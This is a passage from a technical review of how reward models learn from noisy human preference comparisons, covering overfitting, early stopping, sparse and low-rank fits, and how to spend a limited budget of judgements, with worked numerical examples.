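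The paper's theory covers kernel regression, which is equivalent to minimum-norm least squares with a very large or infinite number of features. Suppose the feature variances, in decreasing order, fall as 1/k^a with a above 1. As the number of labels grows, the error added by noise approaches (a − 1)s², where s² is the noise variance. With a = 1.5, this is half the noise variance, and collecting more labels does not remove it. A positive ridge penalty makes the same method benign. If the variances fall faster than any power of 1/k, as with the widely used Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic. The calculation uses an approximation from statistical physics, and its results closely match the paper's simulations.

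This does not contradict the results on benign overfitting. Chatterji and Long require d to grow faster than n, and Bartlett and colleagues find benign overfitting mainly under the same condition. Mallinar and colleagues instead hold the problem fixed as n grows. Even in their setting, a higher dimension can reduce the error. For the Laplace kernel, another common choice, the remaining error is roughly s² divided by the number of input variables, so it is about ten times smaller with 100 inputs than with 10.

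Neural networks that fit every label also showed tempered overfitting. The researchers flipped some of the training labels, then trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles. As the training set grew, the test error levelled off above zero. Across their classification experiments, this error rose about one for one with the flip rate, so flipping 10 per cent of labels would produce wrong predictions for about 10 per cent of new cases. Annotator agreement implies flip rates of 0.16 to 0.25. If a reward model that fit every label behaved in the same way, it would be wrong on about 16 to 25 per cent of new cases. Those flip rates are upper estimates, though, and models trained on preferences may not behave like image classifiers.

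### Memorisation and early stopping

Hastie and colleagues recall a 2016 experiment in which standard image networks fitted every training label even after the researchers had replaced the real labels with random ones. Fitting the training data is therefore no evidence that a large network has learned anything general. A high parameter count doesn't show that it has failed to, because larger networks can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the data equally well, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points out.

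A network tends to learn the underlying pattern before it memorises noise, which offers some protection against noisy feedback. Mallinar and colleagues trained a small network on targets equal to 1 plus random noise with variance 1, so the best prediction was always 1. At first, the errors on training and new data fell together, and the network came close to predicting 1 everywhere. Once the training error dropped below the variance of the noise, the network could improve its fit only by memorising noise, and the error on new data rose.

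Linear models show why the pattern comes first. With squared loss, gradient descent from zero covers a share

1 − (1 − ηv)^t

of the distance to its final value after t steps, where v is the observed variance along a direction and η sets the step size. With η = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 has covered 99.5 per cent of the distance after 50 steps, while one with variance 0.001 has covered 0.5 per cent. If the signal lies mostly in strong directions, stopping at this point keeps nearly all of it and leaves out the noise that the weak directions would later absorb. Early stopping thus works much like a ridge penalty and has the same drawback for rare properties.

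Early stopping made a large difference in the image experiments by Mallinar and colleagues. When they stopped training at the best moment, networks classifying pictures of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. The same networks showed tempered overfitting when training continued until they fitted every label.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant theory for preferences. It assumes that labels follow a logistic model, which for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. With early stopping, the logistic loss on new cases approaches its best possible value, but if training continues to convergence, the loss grows without limit because the scores do. Ranking also suffers, since any method that fits every label can need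 exponentially many labels to come close to the best accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many in the problem's size. Benign overfitting of flipped labels therefore seems to depend on clear-cut cases, and the ordinary randomness of human choice is enough to make fitting every label a bad aim.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also study training that stops early, but for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They assume that the model's features form two tight clusters and that training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Under these assumptions, flip rates of almost one half do little damage if there are enough judgements, and the bound on the ranking error falls exponentially with the number of features, d. The exponential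 fall depends on each extra feature adding its share of separation between the clusters. Llama-3.1-8B's features for short statements about a particular trait did cluster tightly, but its features for long answers to varied questions may not.

### One pass over the judgements

Developers of reward models have often stopped training after one *epoch*, a single pass through the data. The InstructGPT team noticed that the loss on held-out comparisons could rise after that. During the first pass, the model has not seen each comparison before training on it, so each step on average also reduces the error on new cases. From the second pass on, the model can lower its training loss by memorising individual labels.

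*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to options that people have rarely compared. In its example, option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts its score infinitely far above option 1's, and a language model trained on these scores would choose option 3 despite its true score of 0. If option 1 wins, maximum likelihood puts it infinitely far above option 3, although the true gap is only 1. In a reward model, a feature that differs in only one training pair has the same effect as option 3.

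Zhu and colleagues show why stopping very early helps. After one step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 wins about 731 of its comparisons with option 2 and loses 269, so its net score is about 462. Even if option 3 won its only comparison, its net score is 1, so option 1 stays on top. But the rule also penalises good options that people have seldom compared. An option that wins nine of ten comparisons gets 8 points, while one that wins 600 of 1,000 gets 200.

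Their remedy, *iterative data smoothing*, allows more passes but changes the labels along the way. After each pass, every label moves towards the model's own prediction. In their experiments with language models the rule was

new label = 0.3 × old label + 0.7 × F(score difference).

If the chosen answer starts with a label of 1 and the model gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning, the new label is 0.72. For a pair with many comparisons, the scores should adjust before the labels move far, so the model learns the observed split. For a rare pair, the label moves towards one half before the scores change much, and the model ends up treating the pair as a tie.

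The method still has to stop in time. According to the paper's equations, the only state in which nothing changes is one where every label is one half and every score difference is zero. The guarantee therefore holds only for a limited period, after the scores of well-covered pairs have settled and before their labels fade toward one half.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on answers from HH-RLHF, with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. They drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by a larger reward model, so they knew the true scores. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss with smoothing continued to fall. They also found that it helped to return, after each pass, to the version of the model that did best on held-out comparisons. The labels contained random noise but no systematic errors, which smoothing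 would not remove because the model's predictions would contain them too.

Evidence from 2025 is mixed on whether reward models should still be limited to one pass over the data. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward model was trained on the same data a second time. The developers trained it first on about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabelled by several reward models, and then on about 350,000 better ones. Even for the most reliable pairs, they set the label to 0.999 rather than 1. The optimal score difference is 6.9 for a label of 0.999 but infinite for a label of 1, so this change removes one cause of scores growing without limit.

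*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also trained its reward models for a single epoch. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test for reward models, calls one epoch common practice but cites several projects that had strong results with two or more. Its own experiments included runs of one, two and three epochs. How soon a model starts to memorise probably depends on its size, the step size, the number of judgements and the noise, so checking the loss on held-out comparisons is safer than training for a fixed number of epochs.

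## Reducing the number of directions that must be learned

The estimation error includes the factor d when the judgements must determine every weight. If the true weights have a simpler structure and the fitting method uses it, the error depends instead on an effective dimension that can be far below d. Using features already reduces the number of values to learn, since without them every answer would need its own score. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or about 200,000 for 20,000 answers. Reducing the number of values further requires an assumption about what people value.

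### Finding k features among d

The simplest assumption is *sparsity*, which means that only k of the d features have a weight other than zero. In an example from Yao and colleagues, someone choosing a phone may care about price, camera and interface and ignore everything else. If developers knew the right k features, they could drop the others, and the error would be of order k/n. Yao and colleagues prove that not knowing them costs only a logarithm. The minimax rate falls from d/n to

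k log(d/k) / n.

The logarithm comes from searching for the relevant features. Noisy labels make every irrelevant feature look slightly useful by chance. If the typical squared size of this chance effect is 1, the largest among 2,048 irrelevant features is about 13, and the largest among a million is about 25. A real effect has to stand out from that level, which grows only with log d. With k relevant features, the search covers every subset of k features, and the logarithm of the number of subsets lies between k log(d/k) and k log(d/k) + k.

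The proof that no method can do better uses the same count. It constructs a large family of sparse weight vectors, any two of which differ in many features but are so close together that n labels cannot reliably tell them apart. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and n such noisy bits are too few to identify the right vector in so large a family. If the data cover fewer than d directions, the bound depends on that smaller number.

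The estimator that achieves the optimal rate fits every subset of k features and keeps the one under which the labels are most probable. This takes 75 million fits for 5 relevant features out of 100 and more than 10^161 for 92 out of 2,048, so the estimator is only a theoretical benchmark.

### The ℓ1 penalty

A practical alternative is to minimise

−(1/n) Σ log F(w·xᵢ) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where the second sum is the *ℓ1 penalty*. A ridge penalty pulls a weight towards zero less and less strongly as the weight shrinks, so the weight rarely reaches zero. The ℓ1 penalty pulls with the same strength λ however small the weight is. A feature therefore enters the model only if the labels pull its weight away from zero more strongly than λ.

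Noise in the labels pulls each weight with a strength that falls as 1/√n, and the strongest of d such pulls is of order √(log d / n), so λ should be slightly above that level to exclude nearly all irrelevant features. Developers do not need to know k, and standard software finds the minimum quickly.

The method's accuracy depends on how the features relate to each other. Yao and colleagues prove a slow rate, a squared error of order √(k log d / n), without any assumption about these relationships. They prove a fast rate of k log d / n, which is close to the optimum, under the *restricted eigenvalue condition*. This condition applies to errors in the weights that are concentrated on k or fewer features, so that the absolute errors on all other features sum to at most three times the sum on those features. For every such error, the squared change it causes in the score differences, averaged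 over the data, must be at least half the squared length of the error.

Including both length in words and length in characters would violate the condition. They rise and fall together, so raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes any score. The predictions may still be good, but it is impossible to tell from the labels whether people care about the number of words or the number of characters.

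With 92 relevant features out of 2,048, k log d is about 700. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 7,000 comparisons at the fast rate and 70,000 at the slow rate. A stricter version of the condition is easier to check. For features of equal variance, it requires every pairwise correlation to be below 1/(32k), or 0.0003 here. With 3,200 comparisons, even unrelated features have chance correlations of about 0.018, so a dataset of that size fails the stricter version, although it may still satisfy the weaker condition.

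The constants are also too large for the theory to predict how many labels a project needs. If true score differences cannot exceed 1, the bound for the optimal estimator is roughly 1,300 times k log(d/k)/n. With 3,200 comparisons, this bound is more than 100, but the squared error in this setting cannot exceed 4.

### Sparse fits on simulated and real comparisons

Yao and colleagues first tested the method on simulated comparisons with 100 features. They drew k weights at random, set the others to zero and generated labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the ℓ1 fit had a smaller error than plain maximum likelihood, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered and there were few labels. The best λ fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts. The simulated weights were sparse by design, so the experiment did not test whether human preferences are sparse.

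The researchers then fitted a final layer on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model whose 2,048 features they kept fixed. They used between 800 and 3,200 comparisons from SHP and from rm-static, a dataset drawn from HH-RLHF. The ℓ1 penalty raised accuracy on new pairs at every dataset size, by a reported 3 percentage points or more. They set λ to 0.5/√n without tuning it. With 800 comparisons there are 2.6 weights per label, so almost any sensible penalty should help. Yao and colleagues did not compare their method with a tuned ridge penalty, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from sparsity.

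With 800 comparisons from rm-static, the fit kept about 4.5 per cent of the features, or 92. If 92 were the true k, then

k log(d/k) = 92 × log(2,048/92) ≈ 285,

about a seventh of 2,048. Leaving constants aside, the model would need a seventh as many labels for the same error.

The number of features a fit selects doesn't establish how many matter to people. With 3,200 comparisons, the fit kept 7.5 per cent, or about 154. On SHP, the share rose from 4.2 to 7.2 per cent with more labels, but the true number, k, can't depend on how many labels the developers collected. Quadrupling the labels halves a penalty of 0.5/√n, which admits features with weaker effects. Some of these effects are probably real and were previously too weak to detect, but others may be due to chance, since the penalty leaves out the factor √(log d). When several features contain almost the same information, the penalty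 also tends to keep one and drop the rest. The 2,048 features are the coordinates of the model's last hidden layer, and a preference for a single quality, such as politeness, could be spread over hundreds of them.

The gains were smaller when Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalised only the final layer. A curve fitted to the results for different values of λ peaked 0.9 points above the unpenalised accuracy, both for Llama-3.2-1B and for the much smaller Pythia-70M. Further tests with three models and both datasets gave gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points. In these tests, they tried 13 values of λ and reported the one with the highest average test accuracy, which would produce some apparent gain even if the penalty did nothing. For comparison, moving from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B without a penalty raised accuracy on rm-static by 1.6 points.

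### Do a few qualities explain most choices?

Researchers often assume that preferences depend on only a few features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which studies how to learn from people's comments on individual features, explicitly calls this a belief.

*Sparse autoencoders* provide a more direct test. These networks rewrite a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active features chosen from a large set. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, so counting them is less arbitrary than counting coordinates. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied the method to seven preference datasets and found that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that five to ten concepts, such as a response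 having several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the signal in six datasets.

*SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from such features. It selects the features most strongly associated with either preferred or rejected responses and fits a single scoring layer to them. In a truthfulness test on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model, four of the ten strongest features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for untrue remarks.

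These results support sparsity as an approximation in a suitable set of features, but they do not show that the remaining features are irrelevant. For example, a concept that matters only in medical questions contributes little to the signal in a general dataset. The few dominant concepts may also include habits that the developers would rather not reward, such as a liking for headers.

### Directions that people share

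A model can also have few directions to learn when every feature matters. Suppose developers describe each user by 20 traits and each answer by 2,048 features, and allow every trait to change every weight. The parameters form a table of 20 × 2,048 = 40,960 numbers. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that this table has a low *rank* r, meaning it is the product of a 20 × r table and an r × 2,048 table. Each user's weights are then a mixture of r shared weight vectors. At rank 3, the model has (20 + 2,048) × 3 = 6,204 parameters. The method first finds the shared directions by maximum likelihood at a fixed rank, then restricts later calculations to them.

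The saving is largest for new users, because existing users' judgements have already determined the shared directions. *LoRe* (2025) uses a low-rank structure to adapt a reward model to new people from little data, and reports better predictions for them than the methods it was compared with. In the study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, PRISM participants gave an average of 21 ratings each. If ratings are numerical and features are independent and normally distributed, estimating 12 separate weights from 21 ratings adds 12/(21 − 12 − 1) = 1.5 times the noise variance to the error on new answers, whereas estimating three mixing weights adds 3/(21 − 3 − 1) = 0.18 times. The lower figure also assumes that a new person's tastes are a mixture of the directions found in other people.

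The directions can also come from people's explanations, in their own words, of their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models condense these explanations into a small number of named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. A linear map then locates each dimension among the language model's features, and the preference model works only within the resulting subspace.

### Training part of the network

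Besides keeping d small, training only the final layer leaves the features fixed, so developers can compute them once and reuse them. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) emphasises that this makes research on reward models possible without specialised processors.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a compromise between training one layer and training everything. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction of low rank, in a form that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) writes out for a reward model:

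W′ = W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million. Applied to all four attention matrices in each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers, that still comes to 8.4 million, or about 840 for each of 10,000 comparisons.

Practitioners have noticed that models trained with LoRA seem to suffer less from wrong labels than fully fine-tuned ones. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) offers three explanations. The first is limited capacity, since a correction of rank r to a matrix with d rows and k columns cannot memorise every possible labelling once the number of examples exceeds the order of r(d + k − r). For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this is about 65,000 examples, so with 10,000 comparisons the bound does not rule out memorisation even for a single matrix. The second is a trade-off between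 bias and variance, in which a lower rank fits less of the label noise but also restricts what the model can learn. The third is that training fits the clean pattern before the wrong labels, as in other networks, and the switch between the two depends on the rank and the noise. Unlike the capacity bound, this can apply to small preference datasets, but it protects a model only if training stops early.

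Small reward models can do well with such methods. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) combined a variant of LoRA with frozen layers in models of as few as 400 million parameters. These rivalled models more than 175 times their size on preferences about reasoning and safety, but preferences about conversation remained difficult.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest number of values that training can adjust and still nearly match the performance of the fully trained network. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with about eight billion parameters to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 values. On harder mathematics tests, they adjusted a thousandth of the usual number of parameters and still recovered 90 per cent of the improvement from training.

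Two differences make it risky to apply these figures to reward models. First, mathematics problems have answers a program can check, so the training signal contained none of the disagreement found in human judgements. Second, the tiny updates worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on example solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance, and fitting a reward model to human choices is supervised training. If the same ratio held for reward models, 1,300 to 13,000 values would be enough, similar to the size of a final layer. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for human preferences.

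### Networks on top of fixed features

The d/n rate depends on the score being a linear function of the features. Sun and colleagues show what happens without this assumption. They analyse a neural network that takes d fixed features of an answer, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and learns an unknown smooth reward function from Bradley-Terry comparisons. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error in the predicted probabilities falls as

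n^(−q/(q + d)),

where q is larger for smoother and more regular reward functions. The parameter count of the network is not in this exponent, but the number of features is. To halve the error, developers must multiply the number of comparisons by 2^(1 + d/q). With q = 4, that is 4 times as many for 4 features and 64 times as many for 20. For 2,048 features, the factor is more than 10^154. A linear model needs only twice as many, whatever d is.

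The theorem is the first to show that such reward models approach the true scores as comparisons accumulate, provided that training comes close enough to the best possible fit. It cannot explain why they work with tens of thousands of comparisons and thousands of features, so the true reward function must have more structure than smoothness alone. For example, it may vary along only a few directions in the space of features. The error in a score difference is roughly the error in the preference probability p divided by p(1 − p), so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers of similar value.

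### Pruning irrelevant inputs during training

A network can search for the relevant features while it trains. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) developed R2N, a method for simulated robots that learn from comparisons between two short stretches of behaviour. They added purely random inputs to the robot's observations, so "noise" here means irrelevant features. The labels came from a simulated teacher that always judged according to the true reward.

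R2N starts by removing a random 80 per cent of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward model. After every 100 updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where they would reduce the loss fastest. This tends to keep connections to useful inputs and remove those to random inputs. R2N also applies this procedure to the networks that control the robot.

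In the version published in 2025, Muslimani and colleagues report results with 90 per cent irrelevant inputs on two walking and running tasks and 70 per cent on a task in which a humanoid figure has to stand up. Adding R2N significantly improved all three learning methods they tried. R2N also led to significantly faster learning than an ℓ1 penalty on the reward model. Removing a fixed set of connections at the start came closer to R2N's performance, but R2N still did better on two of the three tasks. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having fewer connections, regardless of which ones are removed. In the earlier version, pruning only the reward model or only the control networks worked significantly less well than pruning both, so better reward learning accounts for only part of the improvement.

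The sparse rate helps to explain why so many irrelevant inputs are tolerable. If 90 per cent of the features are irrelevant, d is 10k, and k log(d/k) is 2.3k. Ignoring constants, a method that exploits sparsity needs 2.3 times as many labels as a method given the relevant features, while one that ignores sparsity needs ten times as many. The experiments do not test the effect of wrong labels.

### What a smaller model cannot express

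All these reductions lower the error from noise by ruling out some reward functions. Ruling them out also introduces error that more labels do not remove, as with any missing feature.

Like a ridge penalty, an ℓ1 penalty affects rare properties the most, but it can also drop them from the model. Suppose the answers in one pair in a hundred differ only in whether they warn about a dangerous dose, and the true weight on the warning is 4. The labels then pull this weight away from zero with an average strength of 0.01 × (F(4) − 0.5) = 0.0048. With λ = 0.5/√n, the penalty is stronger than this pull, and keeps the weight at zero, until n reaches about 10,800. By then, about 108 pairs involve the warning, and people have preferred the answer that includes it in about 106 of them. A person looking at those pairs would have noticed the pattern much sooner. Developers can avoid the problem by rescaling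 all features to the same variance before the fit, but rare features are then also more likely to enter the model by chance.

*Probing Preference Representations* introduces a test with six tasks, each for a different dimension of preference, and finds that existing reward models often fail to capture several dimensions at once. The finding does not show whether the models, the labels or the training objective are responsible.

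### Richer features and disagreement between people

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that when annotators disagree, developers should not always use the richest features available, even if they have enough labels. They split a reward model's excess loss, compared with a perfect predictor of people's choices, into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the features cannot distinguish answers that people treat differently. The *agreement cost* arises when no set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices.

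In a case adapted from their example, answer A has a caveat, B has an illustration, and C has both. Three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. A model whose only feature is the caveat must give A and C the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, although two of the three people prefer C. With both features, the model can give each answer its own score. To match the votes, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A would each have to be log 2, but they always add up to zero, so the best the model can do is score all three answers equally.

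Richer features reduce the embedding loss and reveal more of these cycles. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls as features are added, although the cost itself need not rise each time. They tested the result on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations. As they described the items in more detail, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

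Adding features cannot by itself explain the rise in the total loss. A model with more features can always give every answer the score it had with fewer, so the lowest achievable total cannot increase. In the example, both models do best by predicting an even split for every pair, and the second feature only moves loss from one part of the total to the other. The increases in the experiments therefore probably reflect how the researchers fitted the scores. Extra features still make learning harder when judgements are limited, because they add weights to estimate, and they help little where they mainly reveal disagreements that no score can represent.

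Training the features and the scores together doesn't reliably find the right balance. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated training in which each round shifts the answers towards high-scoring ones, and prove that the process does not guarantee a reduction in either source of loss. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total loss increased.

How much this matters depends on how common such cycles are. The Chatbot Arena votes that Xing examined departed only slightly from a single set of scores. But those votes compared whole language models across many prompts, and pooling them can hide cycles between individual answers to the same question.

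## Spending a limited budget of judgements

Developers who can pay for only n judgements have to decide which pairs to label and whether to label any pair more than once. Both decisions matter more as the number of parameters approaches n.

### Repeated or fresh labels

Suppose people have a flip rate h of 0.25, and developers ask for three labels on every pair and keep the majority. The majority is wrong if people flip at least two of the three labels, which happens with probability

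3h²(1 − h) + h³ = 0.156.

For a nearly equal pair, a label keeps (1 − 2h)² of the information it would contain without flips. The majority of three labels therefore keeps 0.47, or 0.16 per label. A single label on a fresh pair keeps 0.25, so labelling three fresh pairs once each would give 0.75 in total.

This calculation assumes that the three labels are attempts to record one choice, as when a person with a settled preference answers three times. Treating a 3–0 vote as stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote raises the total from 0.47 to 0.52. The total can't exceed 1 however often the developers ask, because they can learn only that one choice from the answers.

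If three people label the same close pair, their choices are independent under the Bradley-Terry model. Their votes then contain a total Fisher information of 0.75, as much as labels on three new pairs that are equally close. Recording only the majority label reduces this to 0.56, so the dataset loses a quarter of the information about its close pairs.

Even separate votes have a drawback in high dimensions, because they cover fewer directions. Suppose people give n numerical ratings, r for each answer, with independent errors of variance 1. Averaging divides the noise variance by r, but it also leaves only n/r different answers. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the added error on new answers is then

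d / (n − r(d + 1)).

For 900 ratings, this gives:

| Parameters (d) | 900 answers rated once | 300 answers rated three times |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 250 | 0.39 | 1.7 |

Repetition adds almost no error with 20 parameters but more than quadruples the error with 250, because 300 answers are barely enough to determine 250 weights.

Repetition can still be the better choice. If only 300 suitable answers exist, developers can't buy more. Preparing a pair may also cost more than labelling it, as when an engineer has to run two programs before anyone can judge them. In the example with a majority of three, repetition gives more information for the money once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times the price of a label.

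Very unequal pairs are another exception. With a score difference of 4.2 and a flip rate of 0.25, nearly all labels that favour the worse answer are accidental flips, and a majority vote removes most of them. Recording the same choice nine times and taking the majority gives 18 per cent more information about the size of the difference than single labels on nine fresh pairs.

Developers also need some repeated labels to estimate the noise. If two annotators label the same 200 pairs and agree on 62.5 per cent of them, the implied flip rate is 0.25, but sampling error leaves a range from 0.19 to 0.33. With 1,000 pairs, the range is 0.22 to 0.28.

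### Choosing informative pairs

*Optimal design* is a branch of statistics that chooses measurements for the information they will provide. For comparisons, it starts from the matrix

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which adds up the information that the comparisons so far contain about each direction. For a candidate pair with feature differences x, the quantity xᵀM⁻¹x is approximately the variance of its estimated score difference. A common aim is to make the determinant of M as large as possible, since this makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by

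1 + p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x.

The best next pair is therefore one whose score difference is still uncertain and over which people are likely to be evenly split.

In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, only ten pairs differ in a caveat. If the other 990 differ only in correctness, and the true weights are 4 on correctness and 0.2 on the caveat, the typical errors in the two estimated weights are about 0.24 and 0.64. The determinant of the information matrix is largest with 500 pairs of each kind. That split reduces the error on the caveat to about 0.09 and raises the error on correctness only to about 0.34.

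Developers could learn more about correctness by pairing correct answers with wrong ones that have other strengths worth about 4 points. A nearly tied pair contains 14 times as much information about its score difference as a pair that differs only in correctness. Developers would then need other comparisons to establish what those strengths are worth.

Developers need a rough estimate of the weights to find near ties, so they have to work in rounds, fitting the model and then using it to choose the next pairs, a method called *active learning*. A poor early fit can lead developers to choose the wrong pairs in later rounds, and the fitted scores may be badly inflated when there are few labels per weight.

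Good design corrects poor coverage but does not remove the factor d. A theorem Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 implies that, for numerical labels, the best design keeps the variance of the estimated score to at most d/n times the noise variance for every available case, and that no design achieves a lower maximum.

Another way to save labels is to combine them with comparisons. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies models that sort cases into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable answers. If people can say which of two answers is more likely to be acceptable, their comparisons put the answers in order. Direct labels then only need to show where in that order the answers become acceptable. Without errors, this takes about ten labels for 1,000 answers, whatever the number of features. Most of the judgements are comparisons, so the method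 saves effort only if comparisons are easier than labels.

### Setting one weight by bisection

*A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) also combines labels with comparisons, but for numerical predictions. The first stage fits noisy numerical labels with the *lasso*, which is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty, and keeps the s features whose weights are not zero (s is a count here, not a noise level). In the second stage, people help set those weights by looking at what two candidate models predict for the same case and choosing the better prediction, whereas in RLHF they compare two answers.

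In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer wants to know what customers would pay for an electric car. Customers asked to name a price tend to round it or stay close to prices they have recently seen. A manager who only has to say whether $52,000 or $41,000 is more plausible for a particular car avoids both problems but can still choose wrongly. Cao and Bayati assume that the manager picks the better prediction with probability F(g/γ), where g is how much closer that prediction is to the truth than the other, and γ is larger for less expert evaluators.

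Suppose one weight lies between 0 and 10, its true value is 4, and the case shown to people depends only on this weight. If people never made mistakes, each comparison would halve the interval, and six comparisons would locate the weight to within 0.1.

*Probabilistic bisection* allows for mistakes by keeping a probability distribution, initially flat, over the possible values. It begins at the median, 5, and asks people to choose between models with weights of 4.5 and 5.5. These weights are 0.5 and 1.5 away from the true value, so if γ is 1, people choose the better model 73 per cent of the time.

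A single answer is too unreliable, so the method repeats the question. It adds 1 to a running total for each vote for the higher weight and subtracts 1 for each vote for the lower one. After m answers, it stops if the total is at least

√(2m log((m + 1)/η))

away from zero. The threshold rises with m to make up for checking the total after every answer, and it keeps the probability of a decision in the wrong direction below η/2. With η = 0.2, even a unanimous vote needs eight answers. At 73 per cent accuracy, a decision takes about 50.

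If the vote favours the lower weight, the method shifts probability towards lower values. For example, it may multiply the probability of every value below 5 by 1.6 and of every value above 5 by 0.4, so that 80 per cent now lies below 5. The new median is 3.1. People then choose between 2.6 and 3.6, and if they favour the higher weight, the median moves to 4.3. The method never rules out a value, so later votes can correct a wrong decision.

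Questions become harder as the median approaches the truth. At 4.3, the candidates are 3.8 and 4.8, accuracy falls to 64 per cent, and a decision takes about 160 answers. At a distance of 0.1 from the truth, accuracy is 55 per cent and a decision takes about 1,800 answers. The method therefore limits the number of answers per question. If a question reaches the limit without a decision, the current value is probably close enough, and the search ends.

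Unlike in a fixed dataset, questions are repeated here to guarantee the minimum accuracy that each update needs, because the accuracy of a single answer is unknown and varies between questions. The guarantee holds only if the answers are independent and people share no bias towards higher or lower numbers. If people favour higher predictions as if these were 0.4 closer to the truth, the search settles about 0.2 too high, no matter how many people answer.

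The first version of the paper, *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons* (March 2024), called the first stage supervised fine-tuning and assumed that people judge how far a whole model is from the true one. It applied the limit on repeated answers only once the search was probably near the target. In the current version, people judge predictions for particular cases, and the limit applies to every question, which fixes the maximum number of comparisons in advance.

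### When comparisons need fewer answers

The method is worthwhile if setting the s weights takes fewer comparisons than additional numerical labels. This depends on how quickly people's accuracy falls to chance as the candidates improve. Cao and Bayati assume that at a distance t from the true weight, accuracy exceeds one half by at least a constant times t^κ. (This κ is unrelated to the agreement coefficient kappa.) If κ is 0, accuracy stays at least a fixed amount above one half until the search reaches the true weight. If κ is 1, halving the distance halves the guaranteed advantage over guessing.

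Distinguishing a probability of 1/2 + a from 1/2 takes about 1/a² answers, so getting within t of one weight takes about t^(−2κ) comparisons. The method sets one weight at a time, which brings the total to s × t^(−2κ). Numerical labels need about (noise variance)/t² answers, but each label provides information about all s weights at once. Leaving out constants and logarithms, comparisons therefore need fewer answers if

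noise variance > s × t^(2 − 2κ).

If ε is the permitted error in the whole weight vector, then t = ε/√s, because the squared errors of the s weights add up. Substituting this gives Cao and Bayati's condition,

noise variance / s^κ > ε^(2 − 2κ).

They call the left-hand side the *label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy ratio*. The condition omits the first-stage labels because their number does not depend on ε and so matters little if the target is strict enough.

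With κ = 0, the noise's standard deviation only has to exceed ε, which it almost always does. With κ = 1, the noise variance has to exceed s, however strict the target is. An appendix to the paper shows that κ is 1 if people judge predictions by their absolute error, as in the bisection above and the paper's leading example. With 10 relevant features of variance 1, the noise would then need a standard deviation above 3.2. With 92 such features, the number the ℓ1 fit kept in one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, it would need one above 9.6.

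### Simulated comparisons and counted dots

Cao and Bayati tested the condition with 100 features, ten of which had weights other than zero. They set κ directly instead of deriving it from predictions, and aimed for an error of 0.1 in each weight. The lasso alone received as many labels as the two-stage method used labels and comparisons together. Over 30 repetitions, the two-stage method had the smaller error more than half the time when κ was below these approximate values:

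| Standard deviation of label noise | Two-stage method wins below κ of | Condition without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.65 | always |

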